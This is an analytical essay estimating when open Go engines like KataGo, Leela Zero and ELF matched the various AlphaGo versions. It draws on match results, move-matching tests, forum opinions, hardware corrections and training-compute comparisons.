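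The ban on thinking during Shin's turns limited KataGo's search too. The second game took about 290 minutes. If KataGo used its full 20 seconds on each of its 145 moves, Shin averaged about 100 seconds per move. If KataGo had also been allowed to think during his turns, it could have searched up to six times as long whenever it guessed his reply correctly. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the search made even ELF's final model about 200 Elo points stronger. At that rate, six times the search would add roughly 500 points. The real gain would be smaller, since KataGo would often guess wrong and programs usually gain less from each doubling as search grows. However, Morse noted that people who ran KataGo for longer at home found different moves in the second game.

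Shin had also improved, rising from fifth in the world to first, and Morse considers him the strongest human player in history by a clear margin. He could prepare against KataGo because anyone can download it and look up its preferred answers, which Lee Sedol and Ke Jie could not do with AlphaGo. Shin's memorized opening in the second game shows how much this can help, but three games are too few to separate the effect of preparation from that of general strength.

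The match was also only three games long, so Shin's 2–1 win is consistent with a true win rate at two stones of anywhere from about 9% to 99%. At 430 Elo points per free move, KataGo's lead in even games could be anywhere from about −180 to 1,040 Elo points. If KataGo would normally win 90% of such games, as FineArt did on Fox, Shin would win the match only about 3% of the time. The winning margins, especially the 11.5 points in the third game, make pure luck a less likely explanation. The result most plausibly reflects a combination of a steep conversion between stones and Elo, weak handicap settings, and a much stronger human opponent. The match is weak evidence that KataGo is only slightly better than AlphaGo Lee.

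A repeat match could distinguish between some of these explanations. Morse has heard that the sponsors want to hold the match every year. The next one might keep the two-stone handicap but turn on the handicap mode and let KataGo think during its opponent's turns.

Shin did not use the blind spot that FAR AI's adversary exploits. That adversary lures KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then surrounds and captures it. The adversary beats KataGo this way but loses to ordinary amateurs, whom KataGo beats easily. According to Morse, KataGo has since trained on such positions and the simplest versions of the trick no longer work, but others probably exist. AlphaGo may have had similar blind spots, so even an exact rating against professionals would not be enough to predict the result of a match between AlphaGo and an open engine.

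## Judging strength from AlphaGo's published games

AlphaGo no longer plays, but records of its games are available. Anyone can run an open engine on positions from those games and check whether it chooses the same moves. This compares the two programs without a shared opponent or a rating scale, but it is often hard to tell what a difference in their moves means.

### What DeepMind released

AlphaGo's games against people were public from the start. In October 2017 DeepMind also published many of AlphaGo Zero's games, including some by both the 20-block and 40-block versions. The World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017) recommended them to human players as material for a lifetime of study. Uberdude, writing in *MuZero beats AlphaZero*, did not think DeepMind had ever released AlphaZero's Go games.

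AlphaGo Zero's published games may not be typical of its play. In RobertJasiek's thread *Different Quality of Play between Current AI and AlphaGo 0*, from the second half of 2019, a user called jann said that DeepMind had picked the games by hand and that AlphaGo Zero had searched for a long time on each move. Another user, Bill Spight, thought this selection made the games useless for scientific purposes. Master's 60 online games are a complete set, although DeepMind revealed that it was behind the account only after Master had won them all.

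DeepMind released AlphaGo Teach, an opening library, in December 2017. According to SiliconANGLE's *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind's champion AI, AlphaGo* (2017), it covers about 6,000 popular opening sequences taken from 231,000 human games, along with 75 games AlphaGo played against people. For each position it shows the moves people usually choose, the move AlphaGo prefers and AlphaGo's estimate of the winning chances after each. According to pookpooi's *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)* (2017), AlphaGo also continued every opening for another 20 moves, which brought the total to about 370,000 positions.

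The evaluations come from Master because the library's schedule was tied to the AlphaGo Zero paper. According to DeepMind's website, quoted in *AlphaGo Teach discussion*, each move got its own search of 10 million simulations. Each search took about ten minutes, so 370,000 of them would have taken a single machine seven years. Each was also about 3,000 times as large as those in Vargo's tests of Leela Zero. The library is therefore a large and careful record of Master's judgment, but it covers only openings.

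### Matching 40 of AlphaGo Zero's moves

In November 2019 a forum user called SHKD19 tested how often open engines chose the same moves as AlphaGo Zero. The test, *Comparison of AlphaGo Zero and Modern Zero Algorithms*, used 40 moves from the games of both AlphaGo Zero versions. SHKD19 gave the positions to about 20 versions of Leela Zero, ELF, KataGo and two other open programs based on DeepMind's method, PhoenixGo and MiniGo, all with the same search limit.

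In many cases the older programs matched AlphaGo Zero's moves better than the newer ones did, which SHKD19 calls "a bit weird". Later Leela Zero and KataGo networks clearly beat earlier ones in direct matches, so the result casts more doubt on move matching as a measure of strength than on the newer programs.

A user called xela suggested that the newer engines might disagree with AlphaGo Zero because they had become stronger than it. In that case, agreement would rise as an engine approached AlphaGo Zero's level and fall after it passed that level, so an engine with a given score could be either weaker or stronger than AlphaGo Zero. SHKD19 replied that Leela Zero's newest 40-block network might be able to compete with AlphaGo Zero, but saw no reason to expect this of MiniGo or any other 20-block network.

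None of the tested engines considered one of the 40 moves, the 36th of an AlphaGo Zero game. A user called jlt gave the position to a smaller network trained on the games of the 40-block Leela Zero, and it also chose a different move. When jlt played AlphaGo Zero's move and had the network evaluate the result, it rated that move 0.3 percentage points better than its own choice. The test would count the network's choice as a failure, even though the network rated the two moves practically equal.

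The user jann objected that the test is circular, because it treats AlphaGo Zero's moves as the correct answers and so no engine can score higher than AlphaGo Zero. In *Comparison of AlphaGo Zero and Modern Zero Algorithms*, jann proposed checking how well the engines predict one another's moves. If KataGo agreed with AlphaGo Zero on half the moves and with Leela Zero on half, for example, AlphaGo Zero would be no more unusual than any other strong program. SHKD19 liked the idea but had no time to compare 20 programs with each other.

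Wu passed on a suggestion from Reddit that AlphaGo Zero had used far more playouts in these games than SHKD19 gave the engines. Wu had not verified it, but noted that a long search sometimes chooses a move that received no playouts early on. Such a difference could make AlphaGo Zero look stronger than it was, but it does not explain why the older engines did better than the newer ones, since they all had the same playout limit.

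Luck might explain the difference. If two programs each have a 50% chance of matching any given move, their totals over 40 moves will differ by six or more about one time in five. Training also affects how often two engines agree, since one may have learned from the other's games, as Leela Zero did from ELF's.

### Mistakes and habits

Go players have also compared the programs by looking for mistakes. In September 2020, Uberdude argued in the wineandgolover thread that Leela Zero and KataGo, even with only tens of thousands of playouts per move, were stronger than AlphaGo Lee had been in its match. Uberdude had reviewed the games against Lee Sedol with these engines and found the lines they preferred convincing.

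In the second game, for example, AlphaGo Lee played a surprising peep, a move that threatens to cut between two of the opponent's stones. Evaluations from both DeepMind's opening library and Leela Zero indicate that the peep was an overplay and would have turned out badly if Lee Sedol had resisted. Their agreement is stronger evidence than either evaluation alone because Leela Zero learned independently, whereas the library's evaluations come from Master, which descends from AlphaGo Lee.

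Uberdude's other argument is based on how programs play one common corner opening, in which a player has to protect two stones from being cut apart. The player can fill the gap between them (a solid connection) or place a stone nearby that makes it possible to capture any stone that tries to cut (a hanging connection). Leela Zero used to prefer the hanging connection but later switched to the solid one, because it makes a threat the opponent has to answer. AlphaGo Zero also prefers the solid connection, but AlphaGo Lee played the hanging one. If programs tend to drop the hanging connection as they get stronger, AlphaGo Lee was at an earlier stage than the later Leela Zero.

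The evidence about AlphaGo Lee is fairly good because it is consistent. Two separately trained programs rate the same move as a mistake, and two programs that both learned from scratch arrived at the same connection. The evidence also agrees with DeepMind's matches, in which AlphaGo Lee lost heavily to its successors. But a few examples cannot show how large the difference in strength was. Every engine makes mistakes that a longer search can find, and Master's 10 million simulations would probably find some in Leela Zero's games too. To turn mistakes into a rating, someone would have to count them for both programs under the same conditions and estimate how much each one hurt the program's position.

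The argument is much weaker for Master and AlphaGo Zero. In the second half of 2019, Kirby started the thread *How strong is Leela Zero compared to AlphaGo?* and wondered there whether the top engines' switch to the solid connection meant that they had overtaken even the stronger AlphaGo versions. AlphaGo Zero had also made this change, so the switch can't be used to tell which program is stronger.

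There is also no later version of AlphaGo to confirm the last one's mistakes, so when Leela Zero or KataGo chooses a different move from AlphaGo Zero, either move could be the better one. DeepMind's library is not an independent check on Master, because its evaluations come from Master.

RobertJasiek argued that the open engines of 2019 were much weaker than AlphaGo Zero, because Leela Zero, as people used it on an analysis website, sometimes misread ladders and misjudged whether groups would survive. Uberdude replied that nobody knew how AlphaGo Zero would play on an ordinary computer. With only 3,000 playouts, even Master might have made embarrassing ladder mistakes, which an opening library based on 10 million playouts would not reveal. Comparing Leela Zero's everyday games with AlphaGo Zero's selected ones is unfair to Leela Zero.

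### Scoring moves by the points they lose

A more precise method is to have a strong engine estimate how many points each move costs. KataGo is well suited to this because, as Barchilon (2020), in *AlphaGo, KataGo, and the future of AI*, explains, it predicts the final score as well as the winner. The loss from a move is

$$L = S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{played}}$$

where $S_{\text{best}}$ is the margin KataGo expects for the player after its own preferred move, and $S_{\text{played}}$ is the margin it expects after the move the player actually chose. Averaging $L$ over many moves gives a score for each program, and a lower average should mean better play. Each move needs a separate search, as in DeepMind's library. Otherwise KataGo spends most of its playouts on its favourite and has only a rough estimate for the alternatives.

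This method would handle jlt's example well, since it would record a loss of about zero instead of a mismatch. But it favours programs that play like KataGo. A program that always picks KataGo's preferred move has an average loss of zero, whether or not those moves are best.

Suppose two moves are equal in value, and KataGo's estimate for each is typically off by half a point. The errors will make one of them look better, by about 0.56 points on average. A program that chooses between such moves at random will appear to lose 0.28 points per move, while an equally strong program that always chooses the move KataGo rates higher will appear to lose nothing.

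The real differences between top programs are probably smaller than that. Morse estimated that KataGo is within one stone, or roughly 12 points, of perfect play. Spread over about 120 moves, that is at most about 0.1 points per move. A program slightly weaker than KataGo might lose only a few hundredths of a point more per move, so differences in style could easily hide a difference in strength.

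AlphaGo also gave up points when it was ahead, and KataGo would count these as mistakes. Looking only at close positions would reduce this problem. Scoring games by Leela Zero and ELF in the same way would also help. Their matches against KataGo show roughly how much weaker they are, so their average point losses would indicate how large a rating gap a given loss represents, at least for programs whose style differs from KataGo's about as much as AlphaGo's does.

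The engine used to judge the games can also be wrong. Facebook published ELF's analysis of a large collection of human games, in which ELF's top choice often had more than 100,000 playouts. According to Spight, ELF still sometimes misread positions where the human's move was demonstrably better. KataGo also made errors on the much smaller 9×9 board. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu recalls that KataGo kept changing its evaluations of 9×9 openings and refuting its own moves. Wu trained a special 9×9 network for several months, but the evaluations of many variations are still unclear.

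The method tends to exaggerate differences of style and miss mistakes that AlphaGo and KataGo share. According to Wu, almost every program tested shares KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups. If AlphaGo made such a mistake and KataGo misjudged the position in the same way, $L$ would be near zero. Exact solutions would avoid both problems, and *Analysing KataGo* (2024) tests KataGo against them, but the full game is far too large to solve.

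### What informed people thought, and when

Without a decisive test, people who knew the programs well have relied on judgment. The table lists their views on specific AlphaGo versions. Some of these views come from forum threads that can be dated only roughly.

| Date | Source | View |
|---|---|---|
| Between mid-2018 and early 2020 | A user in *How strong is leela zero actually?* | Leela Zero is around Master's level |
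| Second half of 2019 | moha, in Kirby's thread | FineArt is about as strong as Master; Leela Zero may be about a stone weaker than FineArt |
| Second half of 2019 | jann, in RobertJasiek's thread | Leela Zero is probably not close to AlphaGo Zero |
| 2020 | Wu | KataGo is very likely much stronger than AlphaGo Lee and probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero |
| September 2020 | A user in the wineandgolover thread | KataGo has very likely passed AlphaGo Zero on equal hardware |
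| May 2026 | Eric Jang | Not certain that KataGo is stronger than AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero or MuZero |

Views from 2019 differ widely. If moha was right about both programs, Leela Zero was about a stone below Master, a gap of somewhere between 240 and 640 Elo points by the conversions in the previous section. moha added that such guesses mean little unless the hardware is specified. jann, however, had seen claims on Leela Zero's chat server that Leela Zero and MiniGo had already reached AlphaGo Zero's level.

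By autumn 2020 there was little doubt that open engines had matched AlphaGo Lee. *丈夫贵兼济,岂独善一身* (2020), an interview by the Chinese Go platform 弈客, quotes Wu as saying that anyone with a high-end gaming PC and a single graphics card could now train a program to AlphaGo Lee's level in a few months. KataGo's training had used far more computing power, so Wu evidently thought it was well past AlphaGo Lee.

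The argument that KataGo had also passed AlphaGo Zero is based largely on its design. The user in the September 2020 thread pointed out that KataGo's network receives information about ladders and liberties (the empty points next to a group, which determine how close it is to capture). AlphaGo Zero's network had to work these out from the stones. KataGo also learns from the score, not just from who won. In 2026, Wu told Go Magic that DeepMind had deliberately kept its design simple to show how well the basic method worked, which left many easy improvements for others. For example, AlphaGo Zero's type of network passes information across the board only in small steps, while KataGo's can combine information from the whole board in one layer.

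These are good reasons to expect KataGo to be stronger with the same network size and hardware. They are less useful for dating when the programs became equally strong, because some of the improvements mainly reduce the compute needed for training, and none of them shows how strong AlphaGo Zero was. The dates in the table are when people gave their opinions, which may be well after the programs became equally strong.

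Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher, spent several months rebuilding AlphaGo with modern tools. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang*, he credits KataGo with a 40-fold reduction in the computing needed to train a strong Go program, but is unsure whether it is stronger than DeepMind's programs. Jang mentioned this doubt in passing, without giving a reason, and did not say whether he meant the KataGo of 2020 or the much stronger networks available in 2026. Wu's more confident view deserves more weight because Wu supports it with an argument and specific comparisons with Leela Zero.

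## Correcting for hardware and thinking time

People who think KataGo has passed AlphaGo Zero often add a condition such as "on equal hardware". The condition matters because AlphaGo's machines searched much faster than the computers most people run open engines on. Assuming a different computer can therefore move the estimated date of parity by months.

### Four ways to compare programs

In September 2020, users in wineandgolover's thread disagreed about which conditions would be fair. People commonly use four comparisons, each to answer a different question.

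| Comparison | What is equal | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal playouts | Search steps per move | Which network guides the search better? |
| Equal time on equal hardware | Machine and time per move | Which program makes better use of a given computer? |
| Makers' best machines | Time per move | Which program would have won a real contest? |
| An ordinary user's computer | Time per move, with the open engine at home and AlphaGo on its match hardware | When could someone at home play an opponent as strong as AlphaGo was in its matches? |

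Equal playouts are the easiest condition to repeat, because a slow computer gives the same result as a fast one but takes longer. The user Mike Novack objected that the chosen number of playouts might fall just before a jump in strength for one program and just after it for another. He preferred equal time, perhaps a minute per move, since people play Go against a clock. The user wineandgolover thought equal time was easier to defend if the hardware was also equivalent, because AlphaGo Lee had used a lot of computing power to make up for its weaker play.

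In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) ran each program in the final matches on the hardware it was designed for. The chess engine Stockfish had 44 processor cores and AlphaZero had four TPUs. That was reasonable for chess, since Stockfish couldn't use a TPU or a GPU. Modern Go engines all rely on such chips, so comparing them this way largely measures who can afford more hardware. FineArt supposedly runs on hundreds of GPUs, and wineandgolover argued that KataGo should then get as many, or unlimited thinking time.

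Go players care most about how strong an engine is on an ordinary user's computer, and this comparison also causes the most misunderstanding. gennan worried that people who heard KataGo was stronger than AlphaGo would picture KataGo on a mediocre laptop, with 1,000 playouts per move against AlphaGo's millions. The result also depends on the year, since an open engine could reach parity on home computers without any change to its network if its users bought better graphics cards.

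A forum match at equal time on a single machine may still partly test how well someone configured each program. Around New Year 2020, a user called splee99 reported a game at 20 seconds per move in which ELF led KataGo from beginning to end. Wu, replying as lightvector in *A new run of KataGo released*, asked about the settings. KataGo's default settings used few resources, and on some graphics cards it ran much faster with lower-precision arithmetic. One version of KataGo could not use that arithmetic, while Leela Zero's engine, on which many people ran ELF, could benefit from it even on older cards. According to Wu, such details can change the relative speed of two programs by a factor of two.

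### What a doubling of search is worth

The most detailed measurements come from ELF. Tian and colleagues played the final model against itself, giving one side twice as many rollouts, at search sizes from 800 to 25,600 rollouts per move. White won 80–90% of the games when it had the larger search, which they convert to a gain of about 250–400 Elo points. Black won only 55–75% with the larger search, a gain of about 35–200 points, and its gain shrank to almost nothing as the searches grew.

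The difference between the colours probably comes from komi. If 7.5 points is too much compensation for moving second, White starts with an advantage. Let $d$ be the value of a doubling and $c$ the advantage of playing White, both in Elo points. White leads by $d+c$ when it has the larger search, and Black leads by $d-c$ when it does, so the average of the two leads is $d$.

This average is roughly 215 to 285 points at the smaller search sizes, where Black did best. It is about 120 to 190 at the largest, where Black scored little more than 50% and White still won 80–90%. The calculation assumes that Elo differences can simply be added together, but it suggests that the gain from a doubling fell by around a third over the range Tian and colleagues tested.

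Self-play could distort these figures, because the side with more rollouts covers all the lines its opponent examines. Tian and colleagues therefore also matched the final model against the prototype, and doubling the rollouts was again worth about 200 Elo points. In the exchange with splee99, Wu wrote that a factor of two is "easily more than 100 Elo", based on experience rather than a particular test. That is a lower limit, so it is compatible with the 200-point estimate. A range of 100 to 200 points per doubling is reasonable for searches of a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of playouts.

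Returns diminish because extra search helps only when it leads the program to a better move. In many positions the program settles on a good move early, and further rollouts just confirm it. Some mistakes remain even after a much longer search. For example, raising ELF's rollouts from 1,600 to 6,400 generally improved its handling of ladders, but it still misplayed some.

Black's results suggest another limit. If White is winning on an empty board, Black can win only when White makes a mistake, and White makes fewer mistakes as both sides search more. But a small advantage decides more games when both players are nearly perfect, so the gain in Elo points doesn't have to fall steadily. White's gain from doubling stayed large across the whole range.

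### Why equal playouts favour larger networks

A test at equal playouts favors a larger network because it ignores the extra computation each position requires. A 40x256 network needs twice as much arithmetic per position as a 20x256 one, so in equal time on equal hardware it completes about half as many playouts. Each doubling of playouts is worth 100 to 200 points, so the larger network loses about that much when the test allows equal time instead.

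This is enough to change the order of the open engines in 2019. Leela Zero's 40-block network #204 led ELF's 20-block final model by about 100 points at equal visits, so it would have been level with ELF or behind it at equal time. That fits Vargo's match, which was nearly even with ELF given twice as many visits. KataGo's June 2019 network, also 20 blocks, was about as strong as Leela Zero's #200 at equal visits. With the same correction, it would have been 100 to 200 points stronger than #200 at equal time.

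The correction is larger for very small networks. A user called And tested a 10x128 KataGo network, which needs an eighth of the arithmetic, against ELF's final model on a GeForce GT 610, an entry-level graphics card. With 120 seconds per move, each program won one game, and the games took about 10 and 11 hours. Two games prove little about strength, but they give an idea of how long it took to test engines on an ordinary computer.

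Real speeds don't follow the arithmetic exactly, because a graphics card works efficiently only when it evaluates many positions at once. Tian and colleagues found that speed rose almost in proportion to batch size up to 16 positions, and more slowly from 16 to 128. During training they filled the batches by running 32 self-play workers on each GPU. A match has only one game, so the search has to follow many lines at once, without the results of earlier ones to guide it. Wu notes that more parallel threads usually make a program weaker at the same number of visits. Comparing programs at equal playouts therefore doesn't completely remove the effect of hardware either.

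### AlphaGo Master's speed against KataGo's

In wineandgolover's thread, gennan compared second-hand figures for the search speeds of AlphaGo Master and KataGo. AlphaGo Master seemed to have searched about a million playouts a minute when DeepMind built its opening library, and gennan guessed that it ran on four TPUs. In August 2020 another user had reported about 100,000 playouts a minute for KataGo on two RTX 2080 Ti cards, then high-end gaming hardware. This tenfold difference is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ doublings, or roughly 330 to 660 Elo points at 100 to 200 points per doubling.

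Other published figures give similar speeds. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero took about 0.4 seconds to run 1,600 simulations during self-play, or about 4,000 a second. If each self-play worker had one TPU, as Tian and colleagues assume, four TPUs would run about 16,000 a second. DeepMind's first AlphaZero paper lists the same speed for AlphaZero in Go, according to a table that a user called kranium copied into the forum thread *AlphaZero beats AlphaGo Zero, Stockfish, and Elmo*.

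| Program and hardware | Basis | Playouts per minute |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Master, probably four TPUs | Opening library | about 1,000,000 |
| AlphaZero, four TPUs | 16,000 positions a second | 960,000 |
| ELF prototype, one V100 | 80,000 rollouts in 50 seconds | 96,000 |
| ELF final model, one V100 | 16,000 playouts in 7.5 to 9 seconds | 107,000–128,000 |
| KataGo, two RTX 2080 Ti cards | A user's report | about 100,000 |

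The KataGo figure is the least certain. According to gennan, the network was 40x384, which would need 4.5 times as much arithmetic per position as ELF's final model. Two gaming cards would then have done several times the work of one V100, so either the network was smaller or the 100,000 included positions the program had already evaluated. For a 40x384 network, the real gap in speed may have been more than tenfold.

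Even at the low end, the correction for a tenfold difference in speed is as large as AlphaGo Zero's 327-point lead over Master. Someone who doesn't correct for hardware could therefore easily confuse an engine that has matched Master with one that has matched Zero.

Correcting for hardware and thinking time can also shift the parity date by months. Suppose that KataGo's 20-block network of early 2020, rated 1,269 in the project's tables, was as strong as Master at equal playouts. To match Master at equal time, with KataGo on the two gaming cards and Master on its own machine, KataGo would have needed a network rated about 1,600 to 1,930. KataGo's third run passed 1,600 later in the first half of 2020 and ended in June at 1,919, just short of the upper figure. The parity date would therefore move from early 2020 to somewhere between that spring and the second half of the year.

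For AlphaGo Lee, equalising the hardware moves the date in the other direction, making it earlier. AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs, 12 times as many as its successors. Restricted to four, it would lose 3.6 doublings of hardware, or about 360 to 720 points. The true loss is probably smaller, because a search spread over many machines is less efficient than the same number of playouts on one. In the summer of 2018, Leela Zero gained about 320 points on the ELF prototype in just under four months. At that pace, gaining 360 to 720 points would take about four to eight months, so an open engine could have matched a four-TPU AlphaGo Lee that much earlier than the 48-TPU version that played in Seoul.

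These corrections assume that doubling the number of rollouts still adds 100 to 200 points in very long searches, which nobody has shown. ELF's tests stopped at 25,600 rollouts. In one minute, KataGo on two gaming cards ran four times that many, and Master ran more than 32 times that many. If a doubling adds only 50 points in searches that long, Master's tenfold speed gave it an advantage of about 170 points rather than 330 to 660.

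DeepMind's ratings provide a rough check for slightly deeper searches. Five seconds of search per move added 2,130 points to the rating of AlphaGo Zero's network. If the 40-block network ran at half the speed of a 20-block one, it completed about 40,000 simulations in that time, or roughly 15 doublings from a single evaluation. The average gain would then be about 140 points per doubling, which is within the range from ELF and Wu. However, the early doublings may have added much more than the later ones, and the ratings may be inflated.

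Going from 1,000 playouts on gennan's laptop to a million takes ten doublings, which would be worth 1,000 to 2,000 points. That range is too wide to establish a parity date, but it supports gennan's warning that KataGo on a laptop might lose to AlphaGo even if KataGo's network is better.

### What the training runs cost

The computing needed to train a network is separate from the computing it uses during a game. A network that took thousands of chips to train can run on one graphics card.

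Wu's figure of 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero's training is uncertain. It corresponds to 5,000 TPUs running for three days. In the final AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues report 5,000 TPUs and 13 days for Go, or 178 TPU-years. An earlier version, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gives 34 hours, or 19 TPU-years, for a run with the same number of training steps.

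| Training run | Self-play hardware | Length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero for Go, early version | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours | 19 TPU-years |
| AlphaZero for Go, Wu's figure | 5,000 TPUs | "several days" | 41 TPU-years |
| AlphaZero for Go, final version | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 178 TPU-years |
| ELF final model | 2,000 GPUs | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, second run | 26–27 GPUs on average | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |

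DeepMind didn't publish the number of self-play machines for AlphaGo Zero, but its other figures allow a rough estimate of the self-play compute. The three-day version played 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds per move. Assuming 200 moves per game and one TPU per worker, that comes to about 12 TPU-years. The 40-block version played 29 million games, and if each move took twice as long on the larger network, it needed around 150 TPU-years.

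There is no fixed conversion between TPU-years and GPU-years, because the chips' relative speed depends on the task. DeepMind compared a first-generation TPU to a Titan V only for running a trained network, and even then called the two designs "not directly comparable". Tian and colleagues found that one of their GPUs generated self-play moves at about half the speed of AlphaGo Zero's TPU workers. They also cite a December 2018 benchmark in which one TPU matched eight V100s. That benchmark timed the training of an image-recognition network, almost certainly on a later generation of TPU than the ones that played AlphaZero's games. Depending on the rate used, 41 TPU-years could equal anywhere from about 40 to more than 300 GPU-years.

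The factor of 50 between ELF and KataGo avoids this problem, since both programs trained on V100s. Dividing 74 GPU-years by 1.4 gives about 53. Wu also compared the arithmetic itself, to reduce the effect of differences in hardware and programming. If a run made $n_s$ evaluations with a network of $b_s$ blocks and $c_s$ filters, its total cost is

$$C = \sum_s n_s\, b_s\, c_s^2$$

For KataGo, Wu counted the evaluations at each network size and treated them all as if they were on a full-size board, which slightly overstates KataGo's computation. For ELF, Wu estimated the number of evaluations by multiplying the moves in its training games by 1,600 playouts and subtracting 20% for positions that ELF had already evaluated. This measure, which Wu calls crude, again gave a factor of about 50.

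The GPU-year figure for ELF also depends on how long its run lasted. Tian and colleagues give nine days in one part of their paper and about 16 in another. Wu counts 13 to 14 days, because the final model came from before the end of the longer period. A nine-day run would mean 49 GPU-years and a factor of about 35.

Part of KataGo's saving came from training networks smaller than its final one for the first 7.5 of its 19 days, beginning with a 6x96 network that needs about a twenty-fourth as much arithmetic as the final one. Wu tested six other groups of improvements in two-day runs, leaving one out each time and measuring how much longer KataGo took to reach the same rating. Each group made training 1.25 to 1.65 times faster, and together they account for a factor of about nine. Wu thinks this is an underestimate, because several improvements were still becoming more useful when the tests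 ended. Some of the remaining difference probably reflects how the ELF team built its system rather than any discovery about Go.

More efficient training doesn't show when an open engine matched AlphaGo. According to Jane Street, KataGo's second run reached ELF's strength with roughly a fiftieth of the computation. But it did so in June 2019, four months after Facebook released ELF's final model, so anyone could already download a program that strong. Efficiency can help an open engine match AlphaGo sooner only if someone uses the saved computation to train a stronger network, as Wu did in the third run.
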